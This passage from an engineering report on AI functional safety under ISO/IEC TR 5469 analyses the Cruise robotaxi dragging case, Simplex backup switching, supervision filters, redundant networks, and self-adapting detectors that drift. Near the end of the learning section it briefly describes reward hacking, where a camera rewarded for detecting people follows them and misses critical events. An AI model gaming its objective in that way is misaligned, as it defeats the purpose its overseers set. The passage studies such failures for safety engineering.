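Several of the five conditions held. Standstill was available, the brakes and steering worked, and nothing in the reports suggests that the car had to move at once. But detection failed. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car then harmed the pedestrian as it moved to the roadside.

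The safe state also depended on the hazardous event being considered. The roadside is safer than a traffic lane if the danger is that another vehicle hits the stopped car, but only standstill is safe if the danger is that the car moves with a person underneath. The pullover addressed the risk of being hit but moved the car with a person underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the pullover as one of several responses intended to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision.

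A safeguard meant for a different problem ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion until its wheels turned at different speeds, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software put the car into a degraded state. Exponent calls the result an immediate stop, but Koopman objects that it counts as gradual on Cruise's own scale. The timeline supports him, because the car took another 3 seconds to stop, while braking at half the acceleration of gravity would have taken about 0.7 seconds even from its top speed of 12 km/h during the dragging. Without the degraded state, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

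### Could the robotaxi have stopped in time?

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent calculated the last moment at which braking would have prevented contact, much like the calculation for the warehouse robot. That moment came 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian had just landed in the lane 6.55 metres ahead. The software sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman replies that the laws of physics did not rule out stopping in time.

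The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, when the robotaxi was still about 23 metres from the point of impact. With half a second for recognition and Exponent's stopping distance, the robotaxi would have needed between 10 and 11 metres to stop. On these figures, it would have stopped in time if it had reacted promptly to the first collision, so Koopman's argument is stronger. Exponent's caution is reasonable for the moment she landed in the robotaxi's lane, because a car that waited until then would have had no time to recognise her.

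It is less clear whether a human driver would have stopped in time. Exponent assumes that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At the robotaxi's speed, a driver who responded in 2 seconds would have stopped about 3 metres short of her, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking.

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. In control-theory terms, they were arguing about which disturbances the design should allow for. A pedestrian thrown in from the next lane is a rare disturbance, but the car had already tracked her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, so there was warning of the danger.

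### Should a car stay put after a collision?

Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software. According to the recall report, an update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The fleet had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the accident. If the true rate was one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one by then was about 39%, compared with only about 5% if the rate was one per 100 million. A single event is weak evidence, but it makes the optimistic end of the estimate less plausible.

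Koopman suggests the design may have reflected public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic by stopping in the street. He thinks the car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff connected within 5 seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. He also thinks the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous.

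Waiting 5 seconds adds little risk on a city street, but in the fast lane of a motorway it could expose everyone involved to a second crash. A rule that the car must always stay put would therefore fail in some of the situations that Törngren and colleagues worry about. Koopman's second requirement is the more useful one because it addresses what went wrong in San Francisco, though a car that cannot sense what is beneath it often could not meet the requirement.

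### Class and reachability are separate questions

Whether a safe state can be reached depends on the equipment, its surroundings and what still works after an error. The class is a grade of the evidence for the AI component, so a safe state may or may not be reachable whatever the class.

| | The equipment can still reach a safe state when the AI errs | The equipment cannot reach one |
| --- | --- | --- |
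| **Class I or II** | A Class II camera network misses a worker, but a laser scanner still stops the robot arm in time. | A Class I formula controls an aircraft's pitch. If its output is wrong, nothing else on board can take over. |
| **Class III** | A general-purpose model plans the work of a press. A light curtain cuts the power when a hand breaks the beam. | The same kind of model steers a car at motorway speed, with no other controller on board. |

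A component's class and whether a safe state can be reached can change independently. A new test method could move a component from Class III to Class II without shortening any braking distance. Driving the warehouse robot at 1 metre per second instead of 2 could make a safe state reachable without changing its neural network.

Under TR 5469, a Class III component can be unacceptable even when a safe state is reachable. The model that plans the press's work can change how often the light curtain has to act, so it is at usage level C, which excludes Class III components. In the aircraft example, the component is well understood but has no substitute, so safety depends entirely on its errors being rare enough.

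The answers can still affect each other, because a network's class can depend on the SIL it must meet. If the laser scanner provides most of the risk reduction on the robot arm, the camera network may have to meet SIL 1 instead of SIL 3, which could move it from Class III to Class II.

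## Which designs reach the safe state when the AI component is wrong?

On the robot arm, a laser scanner can stop the drives after the camera network has missed someone. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 covers designs of this sort, and the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on better AI. It describes three patterns:

- *Backup switching.* A monitor watches for danger and hands control to a simpler function, usually one without AI.
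- *Supervision.* A function keeps the AI component's outputs within limits known to be safe.
- *Redundancy.* Several AI components do the same job, and a voter or aggregator combines their outputs.

In their slides on the 2022 draft, Egawa and Mariani reserved redundancy for cases where engineers have neither a backup nor safe limits. The published report omits that condition. Under it, teams can combine the patterns, though one pattern can be enough. The old condition is still good advice, because redundancy relies on AI components to check one another.

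### Switching to a backup

In each cycle, the AI component proposes an action, the monitor checks it, and a switch passes on either that action or the backup's command. TR 5469 describes monitors that look at the input, the internal state or the output. An input monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, but simple bounds on the input rarely reveal gaps in those data. A monitor of the internal state may use the network's confidence, which can be high even when the network is wrong.

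An output monitor compares the AI's result with a known boundary or a second model. The Simplex architecture mostly works this way, with a monitor that checks the equipment's state and sometimes the proposed command. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and researchers now apply it to learned ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not match what the AI can do. A warehouse robot's backup, for example, must be able to brake but doesn't need a map. Relying on such a backup reduces performance, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes, because the robot makes no deliveries while it is stopped.

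Engineers need to identify a safe state in advance, along with a backup that can reach it and a model of the equipment good enough to calculate the conditions under which the backup still works.

### When to hand over

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty in designing such a system, because switching too late causes an accident and switching too early makes the AI useless.

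Let R again be the set of states from which the backup can still reach the safe state. If the monitor accepts the AI's command u in state x, it can't intervene again until the next cycle. By then the equipment is in a new state F(x, u, d), where d is a disturbance. The monitor therefore has to check the next state and not the present one:

accept u if F(x, u, d) is in R for every allowed d; otherwise use the backup now

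*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule as an algorithm, first for the case without disturbances. Equipment that starts in R never leaves it, provided that the backup never drives it out. The monitor accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in R. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over in a state from which it can succeed.

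Suppose the warehouse robot is again driving at 2 metres per second towards a person standing still. Its decision cycle is 0.1 seconds, there is no other delay, and it needs 1 metre to brake to a stop. When the robot is 1.05 metres from the person, a monitor that checks only the present state lets it continue because it still has room to stop. One cycle later the robot is 0.85 metres away, and even if it brakes then, it hits the person at about 0.77 metres per second. A monitor that follows the rule brakes at 1.05 metres and stops the robot 5 centimetres short of the person.

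The distance limit also depends on the AI's command. If the AI commands a constant speed, the monitor must reject the command below 1.2 metres. If it commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the limit rises to about 1.31 metres.

Calculating R in advance makes the check fast but soon becomes intractable for complex machines. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the next state in every cycle, but its predictions get less accurate further ahead. The vehicle controller in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* also has to predict how other cars will move, and it assumes they keep their speed and direction for a short time. If the car in front brakes hard in that time, the guarantee no longer holds.

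### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested backup switching on two real machines, each with a neural network as its main controller. The safety functions ran on the same chip as the network, and a hypervisor isolated them from the network's software.

The first machine was a pendulum that a motor balances upright. Its network had 769 parameters and learned in simulation, and the backup was a simple linear controller. The backup's recoverable region was a calculated ellipsoid in which an instability index stays below 1. The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds and handed over to the backup when the pendulum left the region. To prevent rapid switching, it returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability,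 and the backup recovered it.

The monitor did not predict one step ahead, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this. They left it out because their region was a cautious estimate and computing time was short: in 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds in a control cycle. They never saw a failure as a result, which is reassuring but does not prove that none can occur.

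The second machine was a rover that could reach about 3 metres per second. It drove a course of about 20 metres along a corridor about 2 metres wide. As it approached an obstacle, the safety software capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. If the rover got closer still, the software stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. So the rover combined supervision with a backup. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, they simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The caps slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

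Two details weaken the result. The researchers kept the side safety zones small to avoid needless stops, and justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 metre per second. But a safety function shouldn't rely on a property of the component it guards against, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The network and the monitor also read the same three lidar distances, so both would miss a glass door that the lidar failed to detect. The paper shows that the design works in individual runs, but doesn't give a failure rate.

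### The cost of intervening

The same pattern already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked the requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from it that pilots would not regard an intervention as a nuisance if it came in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to pull up.

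*Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025), a talk from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, makes a similar complaint about cautious monitors in cars. It compares braking distances of 24.1 and 9.6 metres, which fit a car at 50 km/h braking comfortably at 4 m/s² or as hard as possible at about 10 m/s². Trapp argues that engineers who use the comfortable figure mix comfort with safety, and that a function responsible only for safety could wait longer before braking. However, braking at 10 m/s² needs dry tarmac, and 9.6 metres leaves no room for delay, so a monitor that always waited until then would brake too late in the rain. Trapp also suggests that the safety function should output an alertness value between 0 and 1, so that the AI can change its plan before the switch happens.

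Designers must also decide whether the backup should hand control back to the AI. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes traditional Simplex as leaving the backup in control permanently once it takes over. This is simple and safe, but it means a single false alarm removes the AI from control for good.

### Can the backup be unverified too?

For some equipment nobody can verify a useful backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore trust neither controller. In every cycle:

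1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it to a complete plan that should end in a permanently safe situation, such as standstill.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The equipment carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If a new plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the equipment follows the old one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the equipment stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

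A test of this design used simulated F-16s that fly towards each other across a circle, with neural networks as the backup. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. With the decision module, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, against a required minimum of 1,500 feet. With fifteen aircraft and the module, it was 1,500.5 feet. In one case with four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the module allowed 1,600 feet and so interfered less with the planned routes.

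All of this relies on the model. In the aircraft tests, the module checked plans with the same equations that moved the aircraft, which no real module can do. Computing time could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so it would simulate fifteen in succession less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, the module could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight, while the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. Faster code or parallel processors would help. Without them, the module would often fall back on the stored plan, so the aircraft would stay safe but make little progress.

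### Confining the outputs

With supervision, the AI component stays in control, but another function limits what it can command. The team must know in advance which outputs are safe in each situation. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that it only imitates the limiter. For example, a warehouse robot that may never exceed walking pace gains little from a sophisticated speed planner.

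Fixed limits on the output also suit moving equipment badly, because a command that is safe at low speed can be fatal at high speed. TR 5469 points to *barrier functions* for this. Let h be the robot's spare distance, which is the distance D to the person minus the braking distance:

h = D − v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed and b is the strongest braking, 2 m/s². The filter lets the spare distance shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains, so that dh/dt ≥ −k·h. For a person standing still, dh/dt = −v − v·u/b, where u is the commanded acceleration. Solving for u gives

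u ≤ b(k·h/v − 1)

The filter passes on the permitted acceleration closest to what the AI wants. With k = 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold the speed) |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Under the switching rule, the AI could hold its speed until 1.2 metres, and then the brakes would come on fully. The filter brakes more gently but starts at 3 metres. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on one simple vehicle and also found the filters slightly more cautious. They recommend keeping a backup for cases where no command meets the condition, for instance after an unexpected gust pushes the equipment out of the safe set.

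Supervision fails when its limits are based on wrong information. If D is the distance to a person and the sensors miss that person, the filter permits full acceleration. Supervision also helps little when the AI component perceives instead of steering. For the camera network on the arm, "person" is the only output that is always safe, and a supervisor that enforced it would keep the arm at a standstill.

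### How much risk does a monitor remove?

Suppose the camera network dangerously errs on 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is a worker's approach, and that a monitor misses 1% of these errors. If the backup always works and the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, the remaining risk is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that 5% of the network's errors have a cause that blinds the monitor too, such as glare on a lens they share. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

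0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595, or about 6 in 100,000

The risk is six times higher. A better monitor would hardly help, because one that caught all the other errors would still leave 5 in 100,000. If a worker approaches once every 20 hours on average, the first result corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, in the SIL 2 band, and the second to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band.

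The team also needs evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's errors. By the zero-failure calculation for Class II components, the monitor would have to catch 299 independent errors in a row to show this with 95% confidence. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 299,000 approaches, roughly as many as testing the whole arm directly against a limit of 1 in 100,000. The team saves time only if it can provoke errors, for instance with images chosen to cause them, and it then has to argue that provoked errors resemble those in service.

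### Voting among several networks

Redundancy can keep equipment working when one component errs, which matters most for equipment that can't simply stop, such as an aircraft. The team needs evidence that the components rarely err together, but it doesn't need to know of a backup or safe limits.

Running one network three times and voting on the results catches a temporary hardware fault, but a deterministic network gives the same wrong output each time. TR 5469 therefore recommends using diverse networks. Different teams can build them, with different training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware or types of AI. This doesn't guarantee that the networks will fail independently. For example, all three data sets can lack examples of a worker carrying plywood if no team thought of that case.

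The next table shows dangerous failures per 100,000 demands. Each network has the earlier error rate of 1 in 1,000, and in the last column 5% of the errors are assumed to affect every component at once.

| Design | All errors independent | 5% of errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one network | 100 | – |
| one network with a monitor that misses 1% | 1 | 6 |
| three networks, majority vote | 0.3 | 5.3 |
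| three networks, stop if any one reports a person | 0.0001 | 5 |

The designs differ by a factor of up to 10,000 if errors are independent, but they are nearly the same if 5% of errors are shared. The team would therefore do better to look for shared causes of error than to add a fourth network.

Stopping when any network reports a person also multiplies false alarms. If each network raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, the arm stops in about 3% of them, compared with 0.03% under majority voting. Three networks also need roughly three times as much computing as one, and each has to be trained and maintained. Combining continuous outputs can create a new danger. If one controller steers left around a person and another steers right, the average of their outputs steers straight toward the person.

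TR 5469 allows teams to use verification and simulation to argue that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. But a simulator contains only the scenes someone put into it, and the networks' shared gaps are likely to be in scenes it leaves out.

### What the architecture does to the classification

These designs don't change the network's class if the required properties stay the same, because none of them changes what engineers can show about the network itself. They may change its usage level.

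The level depends on whether the safety case relies on the network being right. The figure of 1 in 100,000 relies on this, because it is the product of the monitor's 1% and the network's 1 in 1,000. The network is therefore still part of the safety function, at level A1, and the team has to justify its error rate. To move the network to level C, the team must assume that it errs on every demand. The same monitor would then leave a risk of 1 in 100, and it would have to be 1,000 times better to bring the risk back to 1 in 100,000.

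When a laser scanner meets the full SIL by itself, safety can depend on the scanner, the stop function and the calculated stopping distance, which engineers can check by established methods. Hobbs and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the checks get no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat them whenever the AI changes. They caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, because frequent errors would raise the demand rate on the scanner. Trapp likewise keeps the AI that optimises performance out of the safety-critical path but wants it to be highly reliable.

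Moving a Class II network to level C helps because its requirements can be lighter if less risk reduction depends on it. A Class III network is still excluded at level C, however good the scanner is.

### When the monitor has to recognise people

A monitor can't take over the safety burden from the AI component if it needs learned perception itself. A lidar can detect that something is close to the rover without identifying it. But the manufacturer installed the camera on the arm to distinguish people from pallets, and a monitor that checks this must also be able to tell people from pallets.

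TR 5469 permits AI in the monitor if the team can justify its independence from the main component. Trapp shows such a design, in which detectors for body parts check a learned person detector. The body-part detectors add diversity, but a sheet of plywood can make both kinds of detector miss a worker, because it hides the arms and legs along with the rest of the body. If the monitor's alarm stops the robot arm automatically, the monitor is also at level A1, and the team has to determine its class. If the monitor is in Class III, the team has the same problem with it as with the main component.

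A monitor that relies on the same estimate of the surroundings as the AI component has the same problem, even if the monitor contains no AI. In the Cruise collision, the software located the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it. A monitor that used that position to check the pullover maneuver could have approved the maneuver.

The manufacturer can avoid learned perception by using a laser scanner, which reliably detects whether anything is present, an easier task than recognizing a person. The scanner's field can't be made smaller when a camera is added, because the scanner must still stop the arm from full speed if the camera misses someone. The camera can slow the arm early when it detects a person, which makes hard stops rarer. But a stray pallet in the scanner's field still stops production.

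## Why is a self-adapting system hard to classify?

Two notes under TR 5469's table of classes and usage levels deal with learning. The note for levels A1 to C reads "Static (offline) (during development) teaching or learning only". The note for level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function, allows dynamic, or online, learning. A camera network that detects people and stops the robot arm is at level A1, so the table has no cell for one that keeps learning from the factory floor after installation.

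This differs from being in Class III, because the table records that no suitable methods were known for Class III at levels A1 to C at the time of publication, but records no finding for online learning at those levels. The notes also belong to the usage levels rather than the classes, so they apply whatever a component's class, and a formula simple enough for Class I faces the same restriction as a deep network.

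Level D provides only a limited exception. Flehmig and colleagues note that it would permit online updating of their hydrogen forecaster, although they leave the updating component out of their design. Level C suits the forecaster better but does not permit online updating.

### What counts as learning in use

Engineers and machines change AI components after release in quite different ways, and only some of these are online learning.

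The manufacturer of the arm might collect images from its customers' factories, retrain the network, test the new version and release it as an update. This is offline learning, however often it happens, because the learning ends before the new version goes into service. Clause 9.2.5 of the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted treats such updates as normal, because training data are always biased towards the conditions in which engineers collected them. It also calls updating software "a significant undertaking" when functional safety is involved, and recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

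An installed system can also tune a few numbers by itself, within ranges that engineers fixed beforehand. For example, where retraining isn't feasible, engineers can build a model that estimates correction factors from its input data, such as corrections for different lighting (clause 8.4.2).

Finally, the network can change its own weights, or even its structure, while in service. IEC 61508-3 does not recommend dynamic reconfiguration at SIL 2 and above. In its comment on this technique, Annex A distinguishes a robot's individual learning, which reconfigures its weights, from regular updates, which go through a managed process.

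The comment doesn't cover tuning, and it isn't clear that tuning is learning. Many ordinary industrial controllers contain an integral term, which adjusts the output based on the sum of past errors, but these controllers aren't usually called learning systems. A detection threshold that moves with the number of past false alarms works in much the same way.

The line between self-adaptation and retraining can also be unclear. Suppose software on the arm retrains the network every night, runs a fixed set of tests and installs the new version by morning. Training has formally ended before use, but no engineer has looked at the new version. Whether this is still offline learning seems to depend on how much one trusts the automatic tests, and TR 5469 gives no answer.

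### A detector that fails after a month

Suppose the arm's network gives each image a score and reports a person when the score is above a threshold of 6.2. The scores of people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a spread of 1, and those of stray pallets have a mean of 4 and the same spread. With Φ again as the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of missing a person is

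Φ(6.2 − 10) ≈ 0.000072, or about 1 in 13,800

The acceptance criterion is no more than 1 miss in 1,000 approaches, so the detector meets it comfortably at release.

About 500 pallets pass the camera each day, and 7 of them trigger false alarms that stop the arm. To reduce these stops, the manufacturer adds a learning rule that raises the threshold by 0.01 whenever an operator confirms a false alarm.

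| False alarms so far | Days in service, roughly | Threshold | Needless stops per day | People missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6.20 | 7 | 1 in 13,800 |
| 40 | 10 | 6.60 | 2.3 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 71 | 32 | 6.91 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 86 | 7.20 | 0.3 | 1 in 390 |

The detector exceeds the limit after 71 false alarms, which takes about a month. By then, needless stops have fallen from seven a day to one, which the plant's staff probably welcome. If 30 people a day approach the arm, there is about a 60% chance that the detector hasn't missed anyone yet.

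The software has no bug, but it learns only from false alarms. An operator notices a false alarm because the arm has stopped. When the arm fails to detect someone who then walks away unharmed, the operator sees no error to confirm.

Clause 8.4.3 describes two related problems. In *reward hacking*, a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. In the clause's example, a camera rewarded for detecting people keeps following them and misses critical events elsewhere. The other problem, *safe exploration*, is that safety requirements keep a learning system away from dangerous situations, so it has few chances to learn what they look like. The arm's detector, for example, would have to fail to detect people before it could learn from those failures.

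### Drift in a frozen detector

Freezing the network doesn't remove the danger, because the factory can still change. Suppose heavy winter clothing lowers people's average score from 10 to 9. With the threshold still at 6.2, the detector misses 1 person in 390, the same rate as the learning version after 100 false alarms.

This is *data drift*, in which the inputs in service depart from those in the training data. Besides seasons, TR 5469 mentions replacement sensors and inputs from operators that nobody foresaw. In *concept drift*, the inputs may look the same but the right answer changes. The example in clause 8.4.2 is a model that judges how close an operator may come to a machine, after someone has increased the machine's speed without updating the model. For the warehouse robot with its 0.3-second delay and braking of 2 m/s², an increase from 2 to 2.5 metres per second lengthens the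 stopping distance from 1.6 to about 2.3 metres. A person 2 metres away used to be at a safe distance and no longer is. (TR 5469's definition of concept drift states that the distribution of inputs changes as well, which its own example contradicts.)

Drift is the best argument for online learning. A detector that learned to recognise winter coats in November would be safer than one whose training ended in August. Clause 8.4.2 describes systems that detect drift and "adapt to changes over time" as the ideal. This is hard to reconcile with the table's restriction to offline learning, unless "adapt" means that engineers retrain the model and release it again.

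The two failures differ for an assessor, though, because a frozen detector that gets worse is still the model the engineers tested, and they can test it again with pictures of people in winter coats. Before they can retest the learning detector, they have to find out which model is in the machine.

### Which model would an assessor classify?

An assessor could examine the detector as released, with its threshold at 6.2, and might well put it in Class II. But at seven false alarms a day, the software replaces that model after about three and a half hours. Collecting the 2,995 failure-free approaches that would support the criterion takes 100 days at 30 approaches a day, and no version lasts nearly that long.

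Classifying the learning rule instead would not be very useful. The rule is a line of ordinary code that engineers can specify, review and test under IEC 61508, so as code it could be in Class I. But in the example, the rule works exactly as specified and the detector still becomes unsafe. Similarly, engineers can test the C++ libraries under a neural network as ordinary code, but this doesn't show that the network is safe.

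Whichever model is running when the worker walks up to the arm has to protect her, so the assessor needs to classify every model that the rule could produce. The difficulty depends on the kind of change.

The threshold can be easy to check. If engineers cap it at 6.8, it has only 61 possible settings. The team just has to test the highest one, because the chance of a miss rises with the threshold. At that setting, the detector misses about 1 person in 1,450. If that rate is acceptable, the rates at the lower settings are too.

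Weights have no such order. A change that helps with some people can hurt with others, so engineers can't pick out a worst case and test only that. They can't test every possible network either. The small network that balanced a pendulum in the Simplex experiments had 769 parameters. Even if learning could only move each of them up or down by one fixed step, it could produce 2⁷⁶⁹ different networks, a number with 232 digits.

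What a system learns may also depend on the order of its training data. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls a network *commutatively invariant* if it makes the same decisions whatever that order. He cites work in which Ross Anderson's group found networks in public use that lack this property. In offline learning, the order matters less to an assessor because engineers test the resulting network. In service, two arms that learn from the same thousand scenes in a different order could end up with different networks, neither of which anyone has tested.

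Learning also weakens the evidence from a fleet. A fault in a frozen detector is present in every arm of that model, so the manufacturer can correct them all after one incident report. The detectors in a thousand learning arms gradually diverge, so a year without trouble in 999 of them is weaker evidence about the last one than it would be if the detectors were identical.

### Diemert and Weber's types of adaptation

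Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, start from the safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They build on an earlier definition of self-adaptive systems by Weyns and call a system safety-critical and self-adaptive if it meets three criteria:

- It handles changes and uncertainty in its environment, itself and its goals with little or no human help.
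- It consists of a *managed system*, which does the work, and a *managing system*, which monitors and adjusts it.
- The managed system performs functions that could contribute to a hazard, or fail to limit its effects.

The arm with the moving threshold meets all three conditions. The detector and the stop function are the managed system, and the routine that raises the threshold is the managing system. An arm is not self-adaptive in this sense if engineers retrain its network at their desks.

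An adaptation is safe if neither the new configurations nor the switch to them can lead to a hazard. Diemert and Weber then sort adaptations into four types, which they illustrate with a water heater. The hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for longer than 2 seconds. The managing system adjusts the heater's controller so that the water reaches a higher target temperature within a minute.

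| Type | What engineers can show beforehand | Water heater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The adaptation doesn't affect the safety-critical functions. | An independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power if the water gets too hot. |
| I | Every configuration is safe in all intended conditions. | The heater chooses among 10 controller settings that engineers have analysed and simulated. |
| II | Every configuration is safe under conditions specific to it. | One aggressive setting is safe only for fast-flowing water below 2 °C. |
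| III | Engineers can't define the configurations in advance, so they can't show that each is safe. | A neural network changes its weights and layers, and the heater tests each candidate in simulation before using it. |

The capped threshold fits Type II better than Type I. Type I may include any number of settings as long as all of them are safe, but the safety of these settings depends on how people score. If their average falls only from 10 to 9.8, the detector at the highest setting misses 1 person in 740 and no longer meets the criterion. The safety case therefore has to include a condition on people's scores. The threshold without a cap doesn't qualify for Type I, II or III, because engineers can list its settings and see that many are unsafe.

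In a Type II system, each adaptation must add to the conditions under which the system may operate. Suppose a heater in a northern town starts with a cautious setting, measures cold water for a long time, and then switches to an aggressive setting. If the water warms up in spring, the heater should go back to the cautious setting, which is safe in a wider range of conditions. A strict reading of the rule would forbid this, because going back would remove a condition. Diemert and Weber require the safety case to show that violations of the rule are safely handled or sufficiently unlikely, so this may only be a problem of wording.

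Learning is not one of their criteria. In their view, a learning algorithm that only picks among the 10 pre-approved settings can make the heater slow or inefficient but not unsafe. That holds only if engineers also show that every permitted sequence of switches is safe, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

The note to TR 5469's table depends on when the system learns, whereas Diemert and Weber's types depend on whether engineers knew beforehand that all the possible results were safe. Their distinction is closer to what an assessor needs to know, and it separates a capped threshold from a network that rewrites itself. The note is easier to apply, however, because an assessor can quickly find out whether a system learns in service, while proving that every configuration is safe may take months.

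For Type 0, TR 5469 is the stricter of the two. As it adapts, the adaptive heater can change how often its independent valve has to act. This puts the heater at level C, which allows only offline learning. The table therefore has no cell for an adaptive controller behind an independent safety monitor, even though Diemert and Weber would probably choose that arrangement for a real heater. The committee probably did not intend this.

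The taxonomy is still a proposal. Diemert and Weber have tried it only on the water heater. They call this trial clearly insufficient and accept that there may be types of adaptation they haven't thought of.

### Three readings of the missing cell

Read literally, the scheme does not cover online learning inside a safety function. The word "only" in the note supports this reading, as does the warning about continuous improvement in the introduction to TR 5469. The class definitions also assume that engineers develop a technology and then review it, but a system that never stops developing has no final version to review.

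Under clause 8.2, systems that change their own behaviour over time are "considered very carefully" before use at levels A to C. This conflicts with the table, which already rules out such use.

Online learning does not by itself put a system in Class III, which requires that no known method can satisfy the properties. The capped threshold is a counterexample, because engineers can test its highest setting. A rule that put all online learning in Class III would also make the note superfluous, since the table already excludes Class III from levels A1 to C. Clause 8.2 gives such a rule some support. It describes these systems as difficult to validate and warns that they can deviate from their specification and even acquire entirely new functions, but "difficult" falls short of the Class III condition. Many assessors would probably still put a network that freely learns its weights in service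 in Class III.

On the most permissive reading, a self-adapting system can be in Class II if engineers restrict the adaptation. The correction factors in clause 8.4.2 give this reading some support. A comment in Annex A on modifying software also supports it by listing "explicitly planned continuous changes" among the events that a safety plan should cover, although the annex applies only to Class I elements. The capped detector could then be in Class II, with the test of the highest setting as one of its additional methods.

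The note has no exception for small changes, so the manufacturer would have to argue that the learning ended at release. On this argument, the threshold is a stored value, like the integral term of a controller, and the rule for changing it is part of the tested design. The argument is fair if engineers fixed the rule and the range in advance and showed that every setting is safe. Without that evidence, the same argument would apply to any network, because one could also describe all its weights as stored values.

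The literal reading fits the text best for a network that learns its weights in use, while Class II is defensible for tuning within tested limits. Whether an assessor calls the learning network unclassified or Class III makes little practical difference today, because TR 5469 offers no way to use it at levels A1 to C in either case. The distinction could matter later, because a new test method could move a component out of Class III, but only the committee can add a cell to the table for an unclassified one. BSI describes the scope of the follow-up specification, TS 22440, as all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, which at least leaves room for such a cell.

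### Ladkin's argument from adaptive control

Ladkin, of the engineering firm Causalis in Bielefeld, argues that TR 5469's whole picture of an AI system is wrong for *adaptive control*, in which a controller adjusts itself while it steers a machine. In his view, a new cell wouldn't solve this problem.

Ladkin's main examples are two NASA aircraft. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered it to Sioux City by varying engine thrust. NASA later modified an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, so that pilots could use their normal controls while a computer translated the commands into engine thrust. It landed this way in August 1995. According to Ladkin, a deep-learning neural network translated the commands and continued to learn during flight. This claim needs caution because Ladkin cites a NASA project page but shows no design of the controller, and a deep-learning network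 would be surprising in an aircraft of 1995.

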